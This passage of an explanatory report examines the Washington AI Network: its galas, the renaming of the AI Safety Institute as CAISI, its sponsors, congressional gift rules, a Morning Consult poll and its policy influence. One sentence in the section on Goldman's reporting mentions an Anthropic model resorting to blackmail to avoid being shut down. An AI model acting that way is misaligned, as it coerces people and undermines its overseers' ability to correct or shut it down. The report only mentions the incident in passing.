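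Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. The department's list of tasks partly supports both views. Testing for dangerous capabilities continued, but the list leaves out harms unrelated to security, such as discrimination, and makes CAISI the main point of contact in the government for industry.

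The network's posts differ on whether Lutnick broke the news at the gala. In the headline of its June 4 post, the network wrote that he announced CAISI there, but the text below places his speech after a "late afternoon announcement" by President Trump. In a later post, the network wrote that he had "expanded on" news from earlier in the day, and its *AI Honors* page describes CAISI as already "newly announced" when he spoke. The New York Times wrote that he announced it at the gala, and The Georgetown Dish wrote that he "used the evening to make real news".

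The Commerce Department's statement is dated June 3, the day of the gala, but does not mention the event. It attributes the announcement to Lutnick, acting under Trump's direction. The available copy gives no time of day and is marked "ICYMI" (in case you missed it), so it does not by itself show whether the announcement came before the gala. The network's posts are better evidence because the network twice wrote that the announcement came first, although it would have gained from claiming the news for its own event. Most likely the administration announced the change in the afternoon and Lutnick explained it that evening. The June 4 post, however, wrongly described Trump as closing the institute.

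The administration appears to have made the decision before Lutnick presented it at the gala. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on May 29, reported that the administration planned to rename the institute within days. One source had seen a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. The final name differed from the one Axios reported, but there is no evidence that the network or its guests influenced the change. The department may have chosen June 3 with the gala in mind, though nothing in its statement suggests so.

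### The 2026 speeches

Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, the pope's new ambassador to the United States, opened the second gala with greetings from Pope Leo XIV and a prayer drawn from the prophet Micah, according to Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*. He referred to the pope's recent encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and argued that science, business, government, ethics and faith all have a part in guiding the technology, and none should guide it alone. He also said that human dignity and the common good should guide AI from the start of its development.

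The two administration officials the network quoted were more worried about delay. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the United States had tripled its oil production and doubled its natural gas production, while its electricity supply had barely grown in twenty years. Without more electricity, he argued, the country would hold AI back or push it overseas. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who presented Ellis's award, said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". In the quoted remarks, he did not explain how he weighed that against the danger of fielding a system that fails. Caccia and Driscoll each gave a short speech and had no chance to respond to each other.

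O'Leary, who was planning a data centre complex in Box Elder County, Utah, used the evening to accuse China of funding a coordinated disinformation campaign against American energy and AI projects. He promised to build the complex anyway, as "a shining example of what we can do here in America". The network's account of his accusation includes no evidence for it.

A week later Fortune (2026) reported that the planned nine-gigawatt complex would use more electricity than all of Utah and had drawn crowds of protesters. Flavio Hickel, a political scientist at Washington College, told the magazine that China was a "common and comfortable boogeyman" in American politics. A recent Heatmap Pro poll had found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes. There could still be a Chinese campaign, but the poll makes local opposition easier to explain without one.

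In July, two people whom O'Leary had singled out as opponents of the project were suing him for defamation. According to Fortune (2026), they argued that they had "played virtually no role" in organised opposition to it. According to their complaint, one had appeared in a single video about the project and the other had made no public statement about it.

### Other events since the first gala

Members of Congress have continued to attend the network's events. Representative Jim Himes joined a reception with Booking Holdings in autumn 2025, and in early 2026 the network honoured Senators Dave McCormick and Kirsten Gillibrand for their early work on AI policy.

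Since the second gala, the Washington AI Network has reported on a panel at the Aspen Ideas Festival about whether the AI boom is helping everyone or only those at the top. It also covered a reception for Google Arts & Culture, an online collection of museum and cultural material. The German ambassador, Jens Hanefeld, and Karan Bhatia of Google hosted the reception, and the programme featured Bach and the Bauhaus.

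## Members, sponsors and influence on AI policy

Anyone can listen to the Washington AI Network's podcast, but its receptions and gala require an invitation, and membership is one way to get one. On its membership page, the network offers leaders of organisations' Washington offices, executives and other "stakeholders" a chance to build expertise and relationships at invitation-only events with federal decision-makers.

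The page lists no fees or members. Applicants enter their name, title and company, then indicate interest in sponsoring events, attending them, going to the gala or all three. The network uses the same form to recruit members and sponsors and doesn't explain how their benefits differ. Its guest lists don't show who is a member, because they mix members with officials, journalists and other guests. The sponsors are therefore the only backers the public can identify, and the network doesn't publish what each paid.

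### Who sponsored the galas

The Washington AI Network's announcement of the first gala has the fullest list of sponsors for 2025, naming 19 "among others". Goldman (2025) confirmed OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in the Fortune article *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, and The New York Times also named TikTok. For 2026, the Washington AI Network's *2026 AI Honors Recipients Announced; Black-Tie Gala Returns June 3* lists 27 sponsors.

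| Type of sponsor | 2025 (19 named) | 2026 (27 named) |
|---|---|---|
| AI model developers | Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft |
| Chipmakers | AMD | NVIDIA, Qualcomm |
| Other technology and online companies | Booking Holdings, LinkedIn, RhinoAI, Salesforce, Scale AI, TikTok, Uber | Booking Holdings, LinkedIn, Salesforce, Scale AI, TikTok, Uber |
| Energy, finance, media and manufacturing | Bloomberg | Bloomberg, Capital Power, Constellation Energy, General Motors, JPMorganChase |
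| Advocacy groups, trade associations, policy institutes and nonprofits | Flex Association, General Catalyst Institute, GlobalWIN, NobleReach Foundation, Silverado Policy Accelerator | Americans for Prosperity, Build American AI, Flex Association, General Catalyst Institute, GlobalWIN, NobleReach Foundation, Public Private Strategies Institute, Silverado Policy Accelerator, SCSP |

Fifteen sponsors appear in both years. They include Microsoft and Amazon, whose staff attended the network's first event in 2023. The most noticeable additions in 2026 were two public policy campaign groups and two electricity producers, which joined at a time when data centres needed far more power.

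The businessmen Charles and David Koch founded Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation across the economy. Build American AI campaigns for a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. It is the advocacy nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry.

Leading the Future's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). By June 2026, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million on dozens of races. It says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI. OpenAI is not on the 2026 sponsor list, but its president was a major funder of the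 political operation that one sponsor belonged to.

Neither list includes a labour union, a consumer group or an organisation devoted mainly to AI safety. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-hosted a network breakfast in 2024, but no safety group appears among the gala's named funders.

Reports conflict on whether Meta sponsored the 2026 gala, so its sponsorship is best treated as unconfirmed. The network left Meta off both the sponsor list it published beforehand and the one it released on the day. Puresource News and *The AI elite celebrated in Washington while the public pushes back* (Rafael, 2026) name Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as sponsors, but both appear to rewrite the same NBC News report and so count as one source. The network's lists are better evidence of its official sponsors, because it had a strong reason to credit any company that had paid. However, Meta could have joined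 too late to be listed, and it had presented a party at the House at 1229 only six months earlier.

### Sponsors on the stage

Representatives of several sponsors have also taken part in the network's events. NVIDIA sponsored the 2026 gala, where its co-founder Chris Malachowsky received an award and gave a speech. Amazon sponsored the 2025 gala, and Olivia Igbokwe of Amazon Web Services presented an award there, according to the Washington AI Network. Amazon's general counsel appeared on the network's panel about the White House commitments in 2024.

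Meta's case is less direct. The company was a sponsor in 2025, when the Space Llama prize went to three Booz Allen Hamilton employees and publicised Meta's Llama model.

Booking Holdings and the General Catalyst Institute were sponsors in both years. In 2025, each held an event with the network that a member of Congress or federal officials attended. Booking's chief executive has appeared on the podcast.

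SCSP's head, Ylli Bajraktari, received a prize in 2025, but SCSP appears on the sponsor list only in 2026. The 2025 list is incomplete, so SCSP may have contributed that year too. *Celebrating the Leaders Shaping AI's Future* (2025), the Washington AI Network's post thanking that year's sponsors, also promoted a new podcast interview with Bajraktari.

These cases show that the network gives some of its funders publicity, but not that it sells awards. Malachowsky was the only one of the seven 2026 recipients whose organisation was on the sponsor list, and none of the 2025 recipients worked for a sponsor named that year. Sponsorship does not reliably lead to a podcast interview either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each sponsored a gala, but none of them has had a guest on any of the 73 episodes counted earlier. Google is on neither sponsor list, but its president of global affairs has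 been a guest.

### Why officials can attend free

Congress and the executive branch restrict gifts to their members and staff, but both make an exception for large events. House Rule XXV and Senate Rule XXXV let members and staff accept free attendance at a "widely attended" event if the event relates to their official duties, or if they are speaking or performing a ceremonial role. The organiser must expect at least 25 people from outside Congress, and the audience must come from across an industry or represent a range of people interested in the subject.

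The invitation also has to come from the organiser. Under the congressional rules, a company that only contributes money or buys a table does not count as the organiser, so it can't use this exception to give seats to members of Congress. Free attendance includes the food and entertainment that all guests share. A present to take home would need a separate exception.

An Office of Government Ethics regulation lets executive-branch employees accept free attendance at a large gathering of people with varied views or interests only if an agency ethics official decides in writing that the agency's interest in their attendance outweighs the risk of improper influence or its appearance. The test is stricter when someone other than the organiser offers the ticket. When officials speak on their agency's behalf, free attendance on the day of the speech generally does not count as a gift.

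These exceptions were written for events like a gala for 300 or 400 people from government, business and universities. The network's small breakfasts might not qualify, though other exceptions could apply, such as the congressional exception for light refreshments that are not part of a meal. The press accounts of the galas contain no allegation that any guest broke the rules.

A separate lobbying law requires registered lobbyists, and organisations that employ them, to report money they give towards the cost of an event honouring a member of Congress or a senior executive-branch official. Some sponsors' public filings could therefore show what they paid for a gala that honoured two senators.

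### The Morning Consult poll

On the day of its 2026 gala, the network released a survey it had conducted with the polling company Morning Consult. The pollsters questioned 1,501 American adults online from May 27 to 30 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education and region. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.5 percentage points, according to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

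When respondents had to choose between trusting AI and trusting another source, more chose the other source in every comparison. Doctors led AI by 63% to 16%, and even Congress led by 45% to 24%. Only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to give accurate information. Yet in the previous week, 28% had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medicine, and 21% had asked one a legal question. Seven in ten were worried about AI-generated deepfakes in the 2026 elections.

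The network emphasised how the public as a whole differs from "daily users", its term for the 18% who use AI several times a day.

| Question | All adults | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement they trust more on AI regulation | Congress 34%, AI company chief executive 26% | Congress 34%, AI company chief executive 44% |
| Effect of a candidate using AI to write speeches, advertisements or posts | 17% more likely to support, 41% less likely | 43% more likely to support |
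| A local AI data centre | 34% support, 47% oppose | About two-thirds support |
| Always check AI's answers against another source | 15% | 34% |
| Acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it | About 25% | 58% |

The differences are large, but there are only about 270 daily users, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points. Their ten-point preference for an AI chief executive over Congress is about the size of the sampling error for such a comparison, so it may not be real. The gaps on data centres and unchecked advice are too wide for chance to explain easily, but they do not show that using AI makes people trust it, because people who already like the technology are probably more inclined to use it.

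The network also concluded that America is divided by heavy use and "not by party or age". Its release gives no breakdown by either, and only accredited journalists can request one, so other readers cannot check the conclusion.

Some of the other figures are hard to compare. Independent scientists are the most trusted to make decisions about AI, with 54% of people trusting them "a lot" or "some". For AI chief executives, the release gives the 13% who trust them "a lot" and the 34% who trust them "not at all", but not the combined share who trust them "a lot" or "some". The release also suggests that fewer than a third of users consistently check AI's answers. That figure appears to include everyone surveyed, and a third of Americans have never used a chatbot. Among people who do use one, the share who check could be close to half.

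The data centre questions are the most relevant to the sponsors' business. Support rose from 34% to 50%, and opposition fell from 47% to 24%, when the pollsters described a full package of community benefits that included lower electricity bills, subsidised internet, school funding, 500 local jobs, and promises on renewable energy and water. No single benefit offset the opposition. The network called public concerns "movable", but people were judging a generous hypothetical offer that a real developer might not make or keep. It is unclear from the release whether sponsors had any part in choosing the questions.

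Haddad cited the poll to argue that Washington was still debating AI's future while the public was "already living it". The gala's guests included companies that build or power data centres. The poll showed them clearly how unpopular some of their projects were and gave them information on how to win people over.

### Bipartisan forum or industry access?

Democrats and Republicans both take part in the network. The Washington AI Network says it honoured a senator from each party together in 2026. The House members it named among the guests were the Republican Nicole Malliotakis and the Democrats Ro Khanna, Josh Gottheimer and Steven Horsford. Rohit Chopra, who had criticised surveillance by technology companies on the podcast, also attended.

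The gala also puts officials' remarks to the industry on the public record. The network says that C-SPAN, the public affairs channel, broadcast the 2026 programme. The network also posted the whole event on YouTube, where anyone can hear what the energy secretary and the Army secretary said. The year before, reporters could quote Lutnick saying that CAISI would not regulate AI companies.

Goldman's report from the 2025 gala is the strongest independent evidence for a more critical view. She described an audience "packed with D.C.-based policymakers and lobbyists from Big AI", her term for the largest AI companies, and wrote that it applauded when Lutnick said the country must win the AI race. At the gala and SCSP's AI+ Expo that week, she felt she had entered a "parallel AI universe" concerned with national survival. She heard no discussion of copyright or the government's hurried use of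 AI in its own agencies, and no one seemed worried that a new Anthropic model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Goldman also cited a report in which the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, accused AI companies of seeking subsidies and steady government contracts to reduce their financial risks. That criticism is about the industry, and neither it nor Goldman's article identifies a decision that the gala changed. Her account is good evidence of who attended and what they discussed, but weaker evidence for her conclusion that the closeness between AI companies and Washington is "already realigning power and policy".

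By the second gala, speakers were openly discussing the public's distrust of AI. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, said AI had "a PR problem", according to Johnson's Deadline article, *AI Honors Gala Celebrates Innovation While Acknowledging Public Skepticism and Fear*. Oz put much of the blame on popular culture, asking when anyone had last seen a film in which AI was the hero. However, people in the poll had practical worries, such as deepfakes and data centres near their homes. The Verge used a photograph of the honourees to illustrate *The future of AI regulation is courting the strangest, most anxious bedfellows*, an edition of its Regulator newsletter.

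Michele Jawando, the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, gave a different explanation when she accepted her award, saying that Americans worried about AI because they feared being left behind. She then asked the executives and politicians in front of her who was missing from their conversations, rooms and product launches, and what they could do about it. This account comes from Rafael's rewrite, so her exact words may have been different. He and Puresource News report that the hosts had to ask for quiet more than once because guests kept talking during the speeches.

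Her question also applied to the gala. Voters on both sides of the argument over AI had elected the senators and representatives who attended, but most of the event's named funders were companies and groups with a stake in the technology's growth. An audience can be balanced between the parties and still include few people who could lose a job to AI or who live beside a planned data centre. The network is bipartisan, as it says, but its critics are also right that it gives industry access to officials.

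### Other forums in Washington

The network is one of several places where AI companies meet officials. Another, SCSP's AI+ Expo, is much more of a trade and defence event. In 2025, Goldman heard military leaders there discuss Ukraine's drone attacks and procurement specialists talk about speeding up Pentagon purchases, while OpenAI promoted a model running on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The first AI Honors took place during expo week, which made it easier to attract people already in town.

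At Axios's AI+DC Summit, the news organisation's reporters interview officials and executives on stage. *AI optimism collides with public fear* (Axios, 2026), which probably covers the March 2026 summit, reported that Senator Mark Warner called a proposed moratorium on new data centres "idiocy". Warner also warned AI companies that they would face "pitchforks" from the left and the right if they didn't recognise how their technology affected people. Ten weeks later, he accepted his award at the network's gala. The network's guests could therefore hear Warner's views elsewhere, though a gala gives them more chance to speak to him privately.

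The Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and executives together with lawmakers, has been more closely connected to a major policy announcement. Its organisers co-hosted the July 2025 event where President Trump launched his AI Action Plan and held a signing on stage (Fortune, 2025).

Unions have organised separately. In March 2026, labour leaders and some members of Congress met in a Washington hotel to plan a response to the threat AI poses to jobs. Two days earlier, technology executives had met officials and lawmakers at an event funded by companies including OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026).

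### Laws and policies

After the 2026 gala, Haddad called the network "the catalyst for how Washington talks about AI", but she did not claim that it had produced a law. The network's accounts of its galas do not credit it with any bill, regulation or executive order, and Goldman's report does not link the 2025 event to one. The closest case is CAISI, which Lutnick promoted from the network's stage, but the administration's plan to rename the institute predated the gala.

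Informal influence is hard to trace. An official might change a draft after a conversation at dinner, and no one would have to record why. An email, calendar entry or participant's account would be evidence of influence if it linked a meeting at one of the network's events to a later change in policy. Without such evidence, no law or policy can be credited to the network.
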